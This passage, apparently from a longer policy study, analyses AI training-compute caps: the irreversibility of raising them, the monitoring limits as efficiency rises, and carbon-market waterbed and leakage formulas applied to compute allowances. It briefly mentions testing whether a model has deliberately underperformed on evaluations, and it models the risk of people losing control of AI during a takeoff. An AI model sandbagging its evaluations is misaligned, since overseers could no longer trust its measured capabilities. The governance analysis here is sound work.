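Suppose a regulator raises the cap from 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ FLOP and learns six months later that models trained with the larger amount of compute are dangerous. The regulator can restore the old cap, but the models trained in the meantime will still exist.

Barnett explains why ordering developers to delete the models would not solve the problem. The parameters of the largest open models take up about a terabyte and fit on a portable drive. Ordinary training produces many copies, which developers spread across different chips and save at different stages. Nobody has a reliable way to prove to a rival government that every copy is gone, even if it is. A model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train may run on only a few, so inspectors would have to look for much smaller facilities than those they had watched before.

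Lowering the cap prevents new training above the new level but leaves older, larger models in use, so it does little about existing dangers. If the cut proves unnecessary, the regulator can reverse it and developers can resume larger runs.

A mistaken cut still does harm. Patients may wait longer for a treatment that a better model would have helped find, and small developers may go bankrupt. A country that cut its cap alone could lose a technological lead. These losses can be permanent for those affected, but they are easier to limit than the spread of a model that anyone can copy.

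An announced cut may also prompt developers to rush to train large models before it takes effect. If a per-run ceiling is due to fall from 10²⁵ to 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in six months, every developer that can afford a model above the new ceiling has a reason to train it now. The cut could then increase the number of large models in the short term. A total budget limits the rush because developers can use only the allowances they hold, but a per-run ceiling allows any number of runs before the deadline.

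As soon as it announces a cut, the regulator could refuse to approve new runs above the future ceiling. This would be practical under the draft by Scher and colleagues, since every run above 10²² FLOP needs written approval from inspectors before it starts. Runs already under way are harder to deal with. Letting them finish rewards anyone who guessed that a cut was coming, while stopping them wastes compute that the developer used lawfully. Small monthly cuts reduce both problems because each one lowers the ceiling only slightly.

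After a cut to the cap, developers could also keep improving their older, larger models with further training. The draft's post-training limit restricts such training for models that predate the treaty. A regulator that lowered the cap repeatedly would need a similar limit after each cut for every model trained with more compute than the new cap allows.

### What evidence should justify a higher cap

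Whether to raise the cap now or wait depends partly on what another year could teach. A simple version of the comparison is to wait if:

p × q × H > B

Here p is the chance that the higher cap would allow a catastrophic model, q is the chance that another year of testing would reveal the danger in time, H is the harm, and B is the benefit of raising the cap a year sooner. Suppose H is 1,000, B is 1 and q is 0.5. If p is 1%, waiting avoids an expected harm of 5 and gives up a benefit of 1, so the regulator should wait. If p is 0.1%, waiting avoids an expected harm of only 0.5, so the regulator should raise the cap. These numbers are invented, and the formula leaves out the value of simply postponing a disaster.

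If nobody uses the year to study the risks, q is close to zero and the case for waiting is much weaker. A government that imposes a cap for safety therefore has good reason to also fund safety research and testing.

Scher and colleagues suggest demanding conditions for lifting their restrictions. Researchers would need a multi-year record of solving problems in alignment, meaning making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend. Experts would have to agree that the methods also work for superintelligence, and governments would need strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous models. A cautious, internationally monitored project would then carry out the development. Governments might also want progress on unemployment and the concentration of power.

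These conditions suit a decision to allow superintelligence, but they would be excessive for a small increase in a cap that still forbade anything close to it. In that case, evaluators could start with the most capable models the present cap allows. The draft already lets its technical body test such models for dangerous abilities and unexpected behaviour, and examine their training data for signs that a developer is teaching them to automate AI research. The body would also track new prompting methods, since these can make an old model much more capable.

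Tests of existing models do not show what a larger one would do. Officials could use the draft's exception for safety evaluations to authorise one closely watched run at the proposed level before raising the cap for everyone. But if that model proved dangerous, they would already face the problem Barnett describes, because nobody could prove that all copies were gone.

A regulator could reduce that risk by raising the cap in small steps and asking evaluators to predict what models will be able to do at each one. Suppose the evaluators have tested models trained with 10²³ and 3 × 10²³ FLOP and correctly predicted, in writing, what a model trained with 10²⁴ could do. This would be some evidence that they could also predict the results at 3 × 10²⁴. It would be much weaker evidence about 10²⁶, and no evidence if developers changed their methods between steps. No published proposal for a cap sets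 out such a test, and sudden jumps in ability could make it unreliable.

Who bears the burden of proof should depend on how a proposal changes effective compute, not on whether the number in the law goes up or down. Because training becomes more efficient over time, a developer that asks the regulator to leave the cap at 10²⁵ for another year is asking to train more capable models. The neutral choice is to lower the cap in line with efficiency gains. Anyone who wants a looser cap should have to show that it is safe, and a regulator that wants a stricter one should have to show why it is needed. Developers are better placed to provide evidence about their own models and gain most directly from training larger ones, although someone independent should check what they submit.

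Requiring proof that a larger model is safe before raising the cap might make the cap permanent, because nobody can prove a model safe before it exists. The law could reduce that risk by stating in advance which test results would justify each increase and requiring a decision by a fixed date.

The restrictions could also end on a set date. Plan A, the scenario described earlier, would pause frontier development in 2035 and restart it in 2040, whereas the MIRI draft has no end date. With a fixed restart date, those who want a longer pause must make the case for extending it. Otherwise development resumes, even if safety research has made little progress. A fixed date is hard to defend if the pause is meant to avoid an irreversible disaster, but governments may be more willing to sign an agreement they know will end.

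### When the cap becomes too low to monitor

Lowering the cap each year keeps it equally strict only while inspectors can find the runs it forbids. At 40% of full speed, 16 H100 chips would need 18 days to reach 10²² FLOP. A cluster of 1,000 chips, still too small for satellites to pick out, would need about seven hours.

Monitoring would probably fail before the cap fell that far. The MIRI draft starts monitoring at a hundredth of its ceiling so that inspectors can catch runs that might exceed it. At the same ratio, a cap of 10²⁵ would need monitoring from 10²³. That threshold would fall to 10²² after 2.1 years at threefold annual growth, or 1.3 years at sixfold. Once the cap reached 10²², inspectors would have to monitor every run above 10²⁰, and a single H100 could complete a run of that size in three days.

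The number of chips that people may own without inspection would also have to fall. Scher and colleagues point out that if efficiency triples each year, the limit on unmonitored clusters must fall by two-thirds each year to provide the same assurance. Their limit of 16 H100s would become about five after one year, two after two years and less than one after three. They doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and think it would be wrong to try.

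Dispersed hardware could further shorten the time a government has to tighten the cap. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett describes how developers could combine many small clusters, each lawful on its own, to train one large model. Governments might respond by limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters or asking internet providers to look for the heavy data traffic that such training creates. But a skilled developer might disguise the traffic, and a stricter limit on cluster size would bring more ordinary owners under inspection.

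Barnett also stresses that the absolute number of untracked chips matters more than their share of the total. Even if inspectors monitor 99% of the world's chips, the remaining 1% may be enough for a dangerous training run. Some chips go untracked because they are smuggled, and governments that expect a cap may secretly stockpile more.

He rates these losses by how easily governments could reverse them. Governments could recover from a failure of monitoring equipment or a refusal to admit inspectors. Gathering up widely scattered chips would be difficult, and undoing an advance in algorithms would be almost impossible. Nobody can identify the point of no return in advance, so he recommends acting early. For example, governments could require tamper-resistant location trackers in new chips and encourage small customers to rent computing power from large data centres instead of buying chips.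 These measures would slow the spread of hardware but would not stop efficiency from improving.

Even if algorithms did not improve and no chips went missing, enforcement could become harder. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models an agreement in which two rival countries pause research on more capable AI but their stocks of chips keep growing. One country starts six months behind. If it secretly resumed research on the first day, it would take 12 months to catch up. If it waited a year before cheating, it would need only 8.6 months, and after two years only 5.7. The longer the agreement had lasted, the less time its rival would have to detect the violation and respond.

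In the model, the amount of monitoring needed to deter cheating is:

monitoring rate = temptation to cheat ÷ time available to respond

The detection rate is the average number of times a month that inspectors would discover a secret programme if one existed. Gan sets the temptation at 0.383, so the required rate is 0.032 at the start and 0.067 after two years. Both countries would rather abandon the agreement than pay for a rate above 0.056, and the required rate passes that level after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring would keep the agreement viable for 31.8 months, while doubling it would prevent the agreement from starting.

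These dates depend on values that Gan chose for illustration, not on estimates of what the United States or China would pay. Gan also assumes that falling behind temporarily is a decisive loss, although in the main example the country that started ahead still finishes first. The general finding that the time to respond shrinks as chips accumulate is more robust than the dates. Gan suggests requiring faster detection as the pause goes on, or restarting development earlier.

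A limit on chips would address the cause more directly, because in Gan's model the time to respond would stop shrinking if the stock of chips stopped growing. A cap on training alone would not do this, because companies could keep buying chips for inference and a government could later switch them to secret training.

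## What other safety, licensing and efficiency rules do under a cap

A government that caps training compute will probably have other AI rules, such as developer licensing, required safety tests or chip export restrictions. Each of these can reduce how much a particular developer trains. Under a total budget, though, someone else can use the allowances that developer no longer needs.

Economists who study carbon markets call this the waterbed effect, because pressing down on one part of a waterbed makes another part rise. Suppose a country in the European Union's carbon market closes its coal-fired power stations. Their owners stop buying emission allowances, the price falls, and a steelmaker in another country finds it cheaper to buy allowances than to cut its own emissions. If the number of allowances is fixed and companies eventually use them all, total emissions are the same as without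 the closures.

### How much of a local cut survives

Perino, Ritz and van Benthem (2019), in *Overlapping Climate Policies*, separate two ways other users can cancel a local cut. Internal leakage happens even if the allowance price stays the same. For example, when the coal stations close, power stations in neighbouring countries burn more fuel to replace the lost electricity. The waterbed effect happens because the cut then lowers the allowance price, which leads other users to emit more.

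Let C be the local cut, L the rate of internal leakage and W the waterbed effect. At the old price, other users take up L × C, so total demand for allowances falls by C × (1 − L). The price then drops until users have bought back a share W of that reduction. What remains is:

fall in the total = C × (1 − L) × (1 − W)

With a fixed number of allowances, W is 1, so the total does not fall, whatever the value of L. A tax sets no limit on the total, so W is 0.

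Many carbon markets lie between these extremes because the regulator supplies fewer allowances when the price falls. In that case:

W = d / (d + s)

Here d is how many more allowances users buy when the price falls by one dollar, and s is how many the regulator withdraws for the same fall. If d is 3 and s is 2, the waterbed effect is 60%. If the price is already at the lowest level at which the regulator will sell, the regulator withdraws every allowance users no longer want, and the waterbed effect is zero.

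Perino and colleagues applied the formula to several real or proposed policies. The European figures are for cuts made in 2020.

| Policy | Internal leakage | Waterbed effect | Tonnes saved overall per tonne cut locally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch minimum carbon price for electricity | 85% | 21% | 0.12 |
| German coal exit | 55% | 21% | 0.36 |
| Dutch flight tax | 50% | 21% | 0.40 |
| Extra carbon fee in California | 9% | 17% | 0.76 |
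| German support for renewable energy | −50% | 21% | 1.19 |

Leakage offsets most of the effect of the Dutch minimum price, because the Netherlands can easily import electricity. One forecast was that the policy would cut Dutch emissions by 26 million tonnes in 2030 but EU emissions by only 4 million. The flight tax, which the Netherlands introduced in 2008 and dropped a year later, reduced passenger numbers at Amsterdam's airport by nearly two million, but about a million more Dutch travellers flew from airports abroad. Renewable energy has negative leakage because German wind and solar power also replaces fossil-fuelled electricity from other countries.

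The EU's waterbed effect was only 21% in 2020 because a reserve was cancelling some surplus allowances. Perino and colleagues assume that the reserve stops absorbing allowances by 2030, so the effect rises in their estimates to 53% for cuts made in 2025 and to 100% from 2030. On those figures, a tonne cut by the German coal exit saves 0.21 tonnes overall in 2025 and nothing from 2030.

These are rough estimates that combine leakage figures from studies with different methods, and the California case is a hypothetical in which neighbouring states have joined its carbon market. The formula follows from the definitions of L and W, so it holds for compute as well as for carbon. The percentages do not transfer to compute, since there is no market in training allowances in which to measure them.

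### A licensing rule under a compute budget

Suppose, using invented figures, that a government issues 100 training allowances and developers want exactly 100 at the current price. A new licensing rule then stops one developer from using 10 of them. Other developers buy the 10 spare allowances at a lower price and train more. Total training falls by 10 × 1 × 0 = 0, where the 1 reflects no leakage and the 0 reflects the fixed number of allowances.

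Now suppose that some of the developer's customers switch to its rivals, who train more in order to serve them, so leakage is 20%. Suppose also that the regulator withdraws 2 allowances for every $1 million fall in the price, while developers buy 3 more, which makes the waterbed effect 60%. Then:

fall in the total = 10 × 0.8 × 0.4 = 3.2

The rivals take up 2 units at the old price, so demand falls by 8 units. The price then drops by $1.6 million, by which point developers have bought back 4.8 of those units and the regulator has withdrawn the other 3.2. Total training therefore falls by 3.2 units, from 100 to 96.8, which is less than a third of the cut the licensing office would see in its records.

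Leakage could be much higher than 20%. In the simplest version of the model by Perino and colleagues, the share of lost output that rivals replace is:

output leakage = m / (m + D/S)

Here m is the rivals' share of the market, D is how strongly customers cut back when the product's price rises, and S is how strongly rivals expand in response. With m at 20%, D at 0.5 and S at 5, rivals replace 67% of the lost output. If they need twice as much compute for a comparable product, leakage in compute is 133%, so stopping the efficient developer raises total demand for compute. Under a fixed compute budget, this would raise the price of allowances but not the total compute used, whereas without a budget it would increase training.

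The same total amount of compute can be more or less dangerous depending on who uses it. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage to the climate whoever emits it, but a unit of compute is riskier when a careless developer uses it. Suppose the developer that lost its 10 units had a risk score of 3 per unit and everyone else has a score of 1. Moving the units to the others lowers the combined score from 120 to 100, even with a full waterbed effect. If the licensing rule instead held up a careful developer with a score of 1, and its units went to rivals with a score of 3, the combined score would rise from 280 to 300.

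### Where the comparison with carbon breaks down

Under a per-run ceiling, developers have no allowances to transfer. If the ceiling is 10²⁵ FLOP and a licensing rule stops one company from training a model of that size, no other company gains the right to exceed the ceiling. There is no allowance price to fall, so W is zero in the formula. Leakage is still possible, because the company's customers may go to rivals, who may then train more models below the ceiling.

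A slack cap has no waterbed effect either, since the licensing rule only adds to the allowances already going unused. With 120 allowances and demand for 100, a rule that removes 10 units of demand lowers training to 90, apart from any leakage. A large enough rule can also turn a binding cap into a slack one. If there are 100 allowances and developers would use 105 if allowances were free, a rule that removes 10 units of demand cuts demand to 95. Training then falls from 100 to 95, which is half of the local cut.

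Something like a waterbed effect can also appear in the market for chips. If the stock of chips is fixed this year and all of them are busy, a developer that stops training frees some of them, their rental price falls and another company uses them. Perino and colleagues draw a similar comparison with fossil fuels. If people will eventually burn all of a fixed stock, a policy that reduces demand in one place does not reduce the total burned. Per-run ceilings and slack caps do not prevent this.

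The company that rents the released chips may use them for inference, which needs no training allowances. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* names serving customers and doing safety research as the two main uses for compute that companies can no longer devote to developing frontier models. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, quotes a filing in which Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool" that it divides among research, customers and other uses. Anthropic also warned in the filing that some of its leased infrastructure might suit its needs poorly if they changed, so not every chip would switch easily between uses.

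If a unit of compute is 10²⁴ FLOP, the 3.2 units saved in the licensing example would let the 70-billion-parameter model from earlier sections generate about 23 trillion tokens. That would fit the aims of the Institute for Progress (IFP), which wants policy to move compute and talent towards inference, new applications or safety, and away from risky automated AI research once it passes a set threshold. But extra inference can feed back into training. The AI Futures Project warns that a developer could have an outside company generate synthetic data and then buy it. It suggests that developers agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on their customers' data.

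A limit on chip production would cover inference as well as training. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) treats the tradable production permits in Plan A as equivalent to a tax on compute and robots that pays for a basic income. The money ends up with the same people either way, but an overlapping rule affects the two policies differently. If a safety rule leads one company to buy fewer chips, a fixed number of permits lets another company buy them instead, whereas under a tax the reduction doesn't let anyone else buy more.

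### Which rules change demand and which change risk

A regulator can work out what an overlapping rule does under a cap by asking how the rule affects demand for training compute and the risk from each unit of compute. The waterbed effect applies only to changes in demand. The table is based on the reasoning below, not on measurements.

| Rule | Mainly changes | Demand for training compute | Risk per unit |
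|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing delays | Demand | Falls now and returns later | Falls only if developers use the wait to add safeguards |
| Mandatory evaluations | Risk | Little change, or a rise if tests count as training | Falls if developers act on the results |
| Security duties | Risk | Slight fall because of the cost | Falls |
| Chip export controls | Both | Falls in the target country and may rise elsewhere | Could rise or fall |
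| Efficiency standards | Both | Could rise or fall | Rises if each FLOP yields more capability |
| Minimum compute shares for safety research | Both | Falls for capability research and rises for safety research | Falls if the research works |

A licensing delay mostly moves training to a later date. Suppose a three-month wait pushes 10 units of a developer's training into next year. If developers can bank allowances, total training over the two years need not change. If allowances expire in December and rivals cannot start new runs at short notice, some allowances will go unused and the total will fall. The delayed model will also benefit from newer methods. If efficiency triples each year, three months adds about 32% to what the developer gets from the same allowances.

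Announcing a licensing rule well in advance leads developers to use more allowances now, because they expect less demand next year and so have less reason to save them. Perino and colleagues show that in a carbon market with a reserve like the EU's, a policy that reduces demand only in the distant future can raise total emissions.

Most evaluations run a finished model, so they use little training compute. Some do involve training. For example, the AI Futures Project suggests fine-tuning a model on AI research tasks to check whether it has been deliberately underperforming in tests. Unless the regulator exempts this training, developers will need allowances for it. If it takes 2 out of 100 allowances, they have 98 left for everything else.

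Testing also improves safety only if someone acts on the result, for example by fixing the model or refusing to release it. Where a compute threshold determines which models need testing, as *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recommends, some developers will train just below the threshold if the tests are expensive. Under a fixed compute budget, they could then use the allowances they saved to train additional models that don't require testing.

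Security duties cost money but require hardly any training, so they leave demand for allowances almost unchanged. They reduce the number of people who can steal a model and use it outside the rules. The draft text *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* shows how such duties could fit under a cap. It bans systems above a "Moratorium Threshold" and regulates those between a lower "Danger Threshold" and the ban. Developers of regulated systems would have to show that they follow suitable safeguards, such as information security, risk assessments, predictions of dangerous capabilities and outside audits. Because the limit applies to each system separately, the waterbed effect could not undo what these duties achieve.

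The effect of chip export controls depends on whether the cap covers the target country. If it does, developers there who cannot get chips will sell their allowances to developers who can, and total training stays the same. If it doesn't, the controls reduce training outside the cap, and domestic allowance trading cannot offset that reduction. Chips that manufacturers cannot export may also become cheaper at home, which would raise the allowance price if the cap is binding, or the amount of training if it isn't. Controls may also push foreign developers to get more capability from each FLOP, as the DeepSeek case suggests, which would raise the risk from each FLOP they use.

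Efficiency standards can work against a cap on training. Bornstein and Bedi describe a deposit that a company would pay before training, in proportion to the energy it expected to use. The company would get part of the deposit back if it trained the model more efficiently or if the finished model ran efficiently. If it saved energy by using better chips, computing would become cheaper and the company would want more allowances. If it saved energy by using better algorithms, it could build a more capable model with the allowances it had. With 100 allowances in circulation, doubling the capability gained from each FLOP would raise effective compute as much as increasing the number of allowances to 200.

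A standard meant to save energy may not reduce total computing even where no cap exists. Bornstein and Bedi report that Google cut its emissions per AI prompt more than thirtyfold, but emissions from AI kept rising because people used it more. Gan cites an estimate that a 1% fall in the price of AI-generated tokens raises short-run demand by slightly more than 1%. If demand rose by 1.1%, and developers halved both the computation and the price per token, total inference compute would rise by about 7%. This estimate covers the use of finished models, and training compute could respond quite differently.

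A minimum compute share limits how a company can divide its chips. The AI Futures Project proposes, for example, that frontier developers devote at least 70% of their compute to outside customers and 25% to safety research, leaving at most 5% for making AI more capable. Because auditors would struggle to tell safety research from capability research, the company would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the safety share. A company that used this share to improve its models would then be paying for research that its competitors could use. But the more a company must publish, the less willing it will be to use its real production code in safety experiments, so the research may be less useful. The AI Futures Project would therefore start the safety share at about 5% and raise it once the system works.

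Even genuine safety research can make AI more capable. In its example, the AI Futures Project assumes that the safety share adds as much to capability as another 5% of compute would, which doubles the effective compute used for capability research. Because the rule sets a proportion of compute rather than an amount, a company whose stock of chips grows fourfold can also use four times as much compute for capability research, unless a cap on training prevents it.

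### When dearer compute makes AI safer

An overlapping rule that lowers the allowance price makes compute cheaper for everyone else. Whether they become more or less careful as a result is the subject of a model by Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*. Developers in it compete to build the best-performing AI, and each divides the compute it buys between performance and safety:

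performance = B × (performance compute)^β

safety = A × (safety compute)^α / performance^θ

A and B describe how productive the developer is. The exponents α and β describe how quickly safety and performance improve with compute. The exponent θ describes how much harder it becomes to make a system safe as its performance improves. Higher performance gives a developer a better chance of winning, but a disaster caused by any developer harms all of them.

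If a higher price leads a developer to multiply both kinds of compute by the same factor, c, its safety is multiplied by c^(α − θβ). With α and β both at 0.5, halving all compute multiplies safety by 1.41 if θ is 2, but by only 0.84 if θ is 0.5. Developers in the full model can also change how they divide their compute, but the condition for greater safety is the same. If developers are identical, more expensive compute makes a disaster less likely only if θ is greater than α/β.

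The model's equations imply that, for two identical developers, the share of compute devoted to safety falls whenever a higher price makes the outcome safer. The outcome improves because the developers build weaker systems, which are easier to control. This is an inference from the model, not a claim made in the paper. A regulator who judged a cap by the share of compute developers devote to safety could therefore wrongly conclude that it was failing.

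Jensen and colleagues also considered giving one developer cheaper compute than the others, which is what a lower risk weight would do. A large enough discount makes a disaster very unlikely, because the favoured developer can win the race easily and spend freely on safety. A modest discount for a developer who is only somewhat more cautious than its rivals often makes a disaster more likely, because the rivals reduce their safety efforts to keep up. This is a serious concern for schemes that require fewer allowances from safer developers, such as Christoph's. Safeguards that lower the risk of a developer's own run could raise the total risk if the resulting discount intensified the race.

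Jensen and colleagues tested their claims by solving the model numerically for many sets of values, but did not prove them mathematically. In the model, developers choose once, at the same time, and cannot enter or leave the race. Whether the higher price under a cap makes the remaining training safer depends on θ and α, and researchers know much less about how safety changes with compute than about how performance does. Until they know more, a regulator cannot assume that the remaining training will be safer.

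### Who gives up compute for safety research

If a rule sets a minimum share of compute for safety research, that compute has to come from another use. Gan compares taking it from customers with taking it from capability research, using a model of one company during an 18-month "takeoff", from AI that fully automates coding to AI that outperforms top human experts at almost everything. The company's compute doubles every six months. At full speed, it uses 50% of its compute for capability research, 45% for customers and 5% for safety.

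The danger in the model is that people permanently lose control of AI. Part of the risk builds up for every month that the company spends at a given level of capability, and part comes with each increase in capability. Safety research produces knowledge that reduces both kinds of risk from then on. If H is the total hazard over the takeoff, the chance of catastrophe is:

P = 1 − e^(−H)

A regulator tries to minimize P within two limits. Customers may lose no more than 11.5% of the value of the services they would have received during the takeoff, and no level of capability may arrive more than 12 months late.

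Taking compute from customers reduces the services they get now but doesn't delay the takeoff. Taking it from capability research does cause a delay. Halving that research's share, for instance, would delay the end of the takeoff by 4.1 months. The delay gives safety knowledge more time to accumulate before each new capability level, but it also exposes the company to risk at each level for longer. Customers are worse off too, because they wait longer for better models and for the compute that capability research will free up when the takeoff ends.

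Whether the compute for extra safety work should come from capability research or from customers therefore depends on how much customers would receive after the takeoff. Taking it from capability research removes more risk per unit of service lost if customers would receive less than 63.5% of the total, while taking it from customers removes more if they would receive above that. If all the compute released from capability research could serve customers, they would have 95%, so the compute for extra safety work should come from their share. If none of it could, they would still have 45%, and some should come from capability research too.

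If customers bear the loss from extra safety research, the best constant policy raises that research from 5% to 14.8% of compute and lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 58%. Doing most of the safety work early lowers it to 51%. This policy starts with more than a third of compute in safety research and returns to 5% halfway through the rise in capability. It works better because early knowledge protects against all the later risk, and because customers lose less while models are still relatively weak. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% rather than 75%, the same approach lowers it to 14%.

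Those two falls are less independent than they look. Under the formula above, each is a cut of about half in H. Gan took the 75% from an illustration by the AI Futures Project, which also gave a risk of 40% under a stricter regime. He then set the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would lower the risk from 75% to 40%, and scaled the 40% to 10% for the lower-risk case. The model therefore assumes that safety research works well, so it is not evidence that moving compute into safety research would halve the risk.

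The 63.5% threshold is also sensitive to the inputs. It rises to 97% if capability research starts with 65% of compute instead of 50%. It can also be as low as 37% or far above 100%, depending on how quickly extra services lose their value to customers. A threshold above 100% would mean that capability research should always contribute. Gan calculates from Anthropic's accounts that at least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers. That share includes free users and internal use, but if most of it was capability research, taking compute from research is the better option under the model.

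A training budget would change the comparison, because Gan's model has only one company and no allowances. Serving customers needs no allowances, but safety research that trains models does. Suppose a company moves 10 units of compute from serving customers to safety research, and half of the new work is training. It now needs 5 more allowances, so under a fixed budget, it or another developer must cut other training by 5 units. If the company takes the 10 units from capability training instead, it frees 10 allowances and uses only 5 of them, so it can sell the other 5 to a rival that wants to train a more capable model.

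## Deciding whether savings from other rules should lower the cap

When another rule leaves developers with allowances they no longer want, the regulator can withdraw those allowances permanently or let other developers use them. Perino and colleagues take a carbon market's rules as given when they calculate what a new policy achieves, though they acknowledge that the policy may later change the cap through politics. A regulator designing a compute cap could instead decide in advance how the cap will respond to such savings.

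The right response depends on what the other rule changes. A rough formula, made up for this purpose, separates the possibilities:

total risk = units of compute × capability per unit × risk per unit of capability

The formula assigns ten small models the same risk as one large model trained with as much compute as all ten combined, so it suits a cap on total compute better than a cap on each training run.

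### Three cases

The table starts from a binding cap of 100 units, and the percentages are invented.

| What the other rule does | Cap that keeps total risk level |
|---|---|
| Removes 10 units of demand | 100 |
| Cuts the risk of each unit by 20% | 125 |
| Raises the capability of each unit by 25% | 80 |

If a licensing rule's only effect is to remove 10 units of demand, other developers can use the spare allowances. Training then stays at the cap of 100 units, and total risk stays the same if those developers are as careful as the one that stopped. Retiring the 10 allowances would lower training to 90 units. That is stricter than the cap the government chose, so the regulator needs a reason to do it. This choice doesn't arise under a per-run ceiling, which has no allowances to retire.

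If security duties cut the risk of each unit of compute by 20%, the regulator has an argument for loosening the cap. Keeping the cap at 100 would lower total risk by 20%. Raising it to 100 / 0.8 = 125 would return risk to its old level and let developers do 25% more training. The argument is reasonable if the original cap was a compromise between the value of training and its risk. But if the duties proved less effective than expected, the regulator could not undo the larger or additional models already trained. Any per-run ceiling should not change, because a lower average risk is weak evidence that the largest model is safer.

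An efficiency standard can require the regulator to lower the cap by more than demand for compute falls. Suppose better algorithms give 25% more capability per FLOP, and developers then want 90 units of compute instead of 100. A cap of 100 would allow 125 units of effective compute, and retiring the 10 unwanted allowances would still allow 112.5. To hold capability constant, the regulator must lower the cap to 100 / 1.25 = 80. If it looked only at demand, it would retire 10 allowances instead of the 20 needed.

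Carbon regulators only have to decide what to do with spare allowances, because every tonne does the same harm. The main difference with compute is that the regulator also has to ask whether the allowances still in use can now train more capable models. The same 25% gain would also require lowering a per-run ceiling from 10²⁵ to 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The regulator should not correct for the same gain twice. If the cap already falls each year in line with measured efficiency, those cuts will already account for most of what the standard achieves. A rule can also have several effects at once. If it raises capability per unit of compute by 25% and cuts the risk of a given capability by 20%, total risk at the old cap is unchanged (1.25 × 0.8 = 1). A regulator that wants to hold capability constant would still cut the cap to 80% of its old level.

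### Reasons to lower the cap when demand falls

The usual reason for retiring allowances is that other developers will otherwise use them for more training. This is true if the cap binds and the total is fixed. But the number retired should equal the fall in total demand at the old price, which may be smaller than the local cut. In the earlier licensing example, one developer stopped using 10 units but its rivals took up 2 of them at once, so the regulator should retire at most 8.

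Extra training elsewhere may also be acceptable, for example when a careless developer's allowances go to careful developers. A government that wants less training overall needs to retire those allowances.

Another reason is that the original cap may have assumed no other rules. Suppose the regulator expected demand of 120 units and chose a cap of 100, accepting the loss of the 20 least valuable units of training. If a licensing rule then cuts demand to 110, the cap prevents only 10 units, and the regulator could tighten it at less cost than before. With the straight-line curves used earlier to compare a tax with a cap, the best share of the savings to retire is:

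share to retire = c / (b + c)

As before, b is how steeply harm rises and c is how steeply the value of a unit falls. With c at 1, the regulator should retire 80% of the savings if b is 0.25 but only 20% if b is 4. When harm rises steeply, the cap should already be close to the dangerous level, and that level stays the same when developers want less compute. When every unit adds the same harm, the regulator should retire all the savings.

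This formula is inferred from a standard model, not measured. In *An endogenous emissions cap produces a green paradox*, Gerlagh, Heijmans and Rosendahl (2021) reach a similar conclusion for carbon. They say that cutting future supply when current demand falls brings substantial benefits because climate damage depends on cumulative emissions. For compute, steeply rising harm is one of the best arguments cap supporters have for choosing a cap over a tax, but it also weakens the case for lowering the cap when other rules save compute.

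### Reasons to leave it alone

Lowering the cap counts the savings twice if the original level already assumed them. Suppose the regulator knew the licensing rule was coming, expected demand of 110 and chose a cap of 90. Retiring another 10 allowances when licensing began would lower the cap to 80 for a saving already included in the choice of 90. Regulators can check the record to see whether a cap assumed other rules. Aguirre's ceiling, for example, depends on separate liability and licensing rules, so adopting those rules is no reason to lower it. A government can prevent most of these disputes by listing in the law the other rules that its cap assumes.

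A second objection is that retirement makes supply unpredictable. A developer cannot plan next year's training well if an official may withdraw a tenth of the allowances whenever another agency acts. But if the regulator leaves the cap alone, the allowance price drops when demand does, so it has to choose between a steadier supply and a steadier price. Developers can plan for cuts if the regulator announces them well ahead and takes them from allowances it has not yet issued.

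Sudden cuts are harder to plan for. The EU carbon market's reserve absorbs surplus allowances at fixed triggers. In a simulation by Gerlagh and colleagues, these triggers made three price paths possible, starting at €21.0, €21.3 and €21.4 a tonne. Total cancellations on the lowest and highest paths differed by nearly 200 million tonnes, roughly a year of Dutch emissions. The researchers warn that a large company could buy allowances to push the market past a trigger, then sell them at the higher price that followed.

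Retiring allowances could also discourage developers from saving compute, depending on whose allowances the regulator takes. If a developer with 10 allowances finds a way to do the same work with 8, it can sell the other 2 for $20 million, at an invented price of $10 million each. The developer gains nothing if the regulator confiscates those 2, but keeps the $20 million if the regulator instead issues 2 fewer allowances to the market next year. The European reserve works the second way, and Gerlagh and colleagues note that companies still have an incentive to save allowances because the reserve does not take those they already hold.

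The objection applies more strongly to governments, which lose revenue when they retire allowances they could have auctioned. Schrems and Meemken (2023) calculated that Germany could have cancelled up to 118 million allowances for coal plants that closed in 2021. Selling them could raise up to €9.6 billion, while cancelling them could have prevented up to €23.3 billion in climate damage. By December 2023 Germany had cancelled none.

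Critics can also say that a lower cap raises costs without any measured fall in risk. A carbon regulator can compare damage with revenue, which the German figures put at about €197 and €81 per tonne. No such estimate exists for a unit of training compute, and Christoph cautions that "compute is not harm" even while proposing permits for it. This objection also applies to the original cap, which the government adopted without such a measurement. It is stronger when the regulator retires more allowances than the other rule saved, because the price then rises and more valuable training is lost. If the regulator retires only the amount saved, the price stays about the same for the remaining developers.

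### How Germany cancelled allowances after closing coal plants

European law allows a member state to cancel some of its own allowances when it closes power stations through additional national measures. German law requires the government to do so, as described in the German Environment Ministry's *German government lays groundwork to cancel more emission allowances* (2025). The government first notifies the European Commission of the closure and the maximum number of allowances it might cancel. It must then give the exact number by 31 May and cancel the allowances between September and December of that year, according to The Brussels Times' *Germany moves to cancel carbon market allowances as power plants shut down* (2026).

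The first cancellation under the coal phase-out covered two units, Neurath A and Frechen, which closed in 2022. The closures avoided about 890,000 tonnes of emissions in 2023, according to the German Environment Agency's *Germany cancels emissions certificates linked to coal-phase out*. Germany planned to cancel 514,000 allowances in late 2025 by auctioning fewer. It did not cancel the full 890,000 because the European reserve had already removed the rest from the market.

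The next notice, Bundestag's *Mitteilung der freiwilligen Löschung von Zertifikaten nach Artikel 12 Absatz 4* (2026), shows the calculation for savings made in 2024.

| | Frechen | Neurath A |
|---|---|---|
| Tonnes saved, from a model of the electricity market | 260,000 | 930,000 |
| Absorbed by the reserve for 2024 | 62,000 | 223,000 |
| Absorbed by the reserve for 2025 | 47,000 | 170,000 |
| Left for Germany to cancel | 150,000 | 537,000 |

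The results are rounded. They fit a simple formula in which the reserve takes 24% of the surplus in one year and 24% of the remainder in the next:

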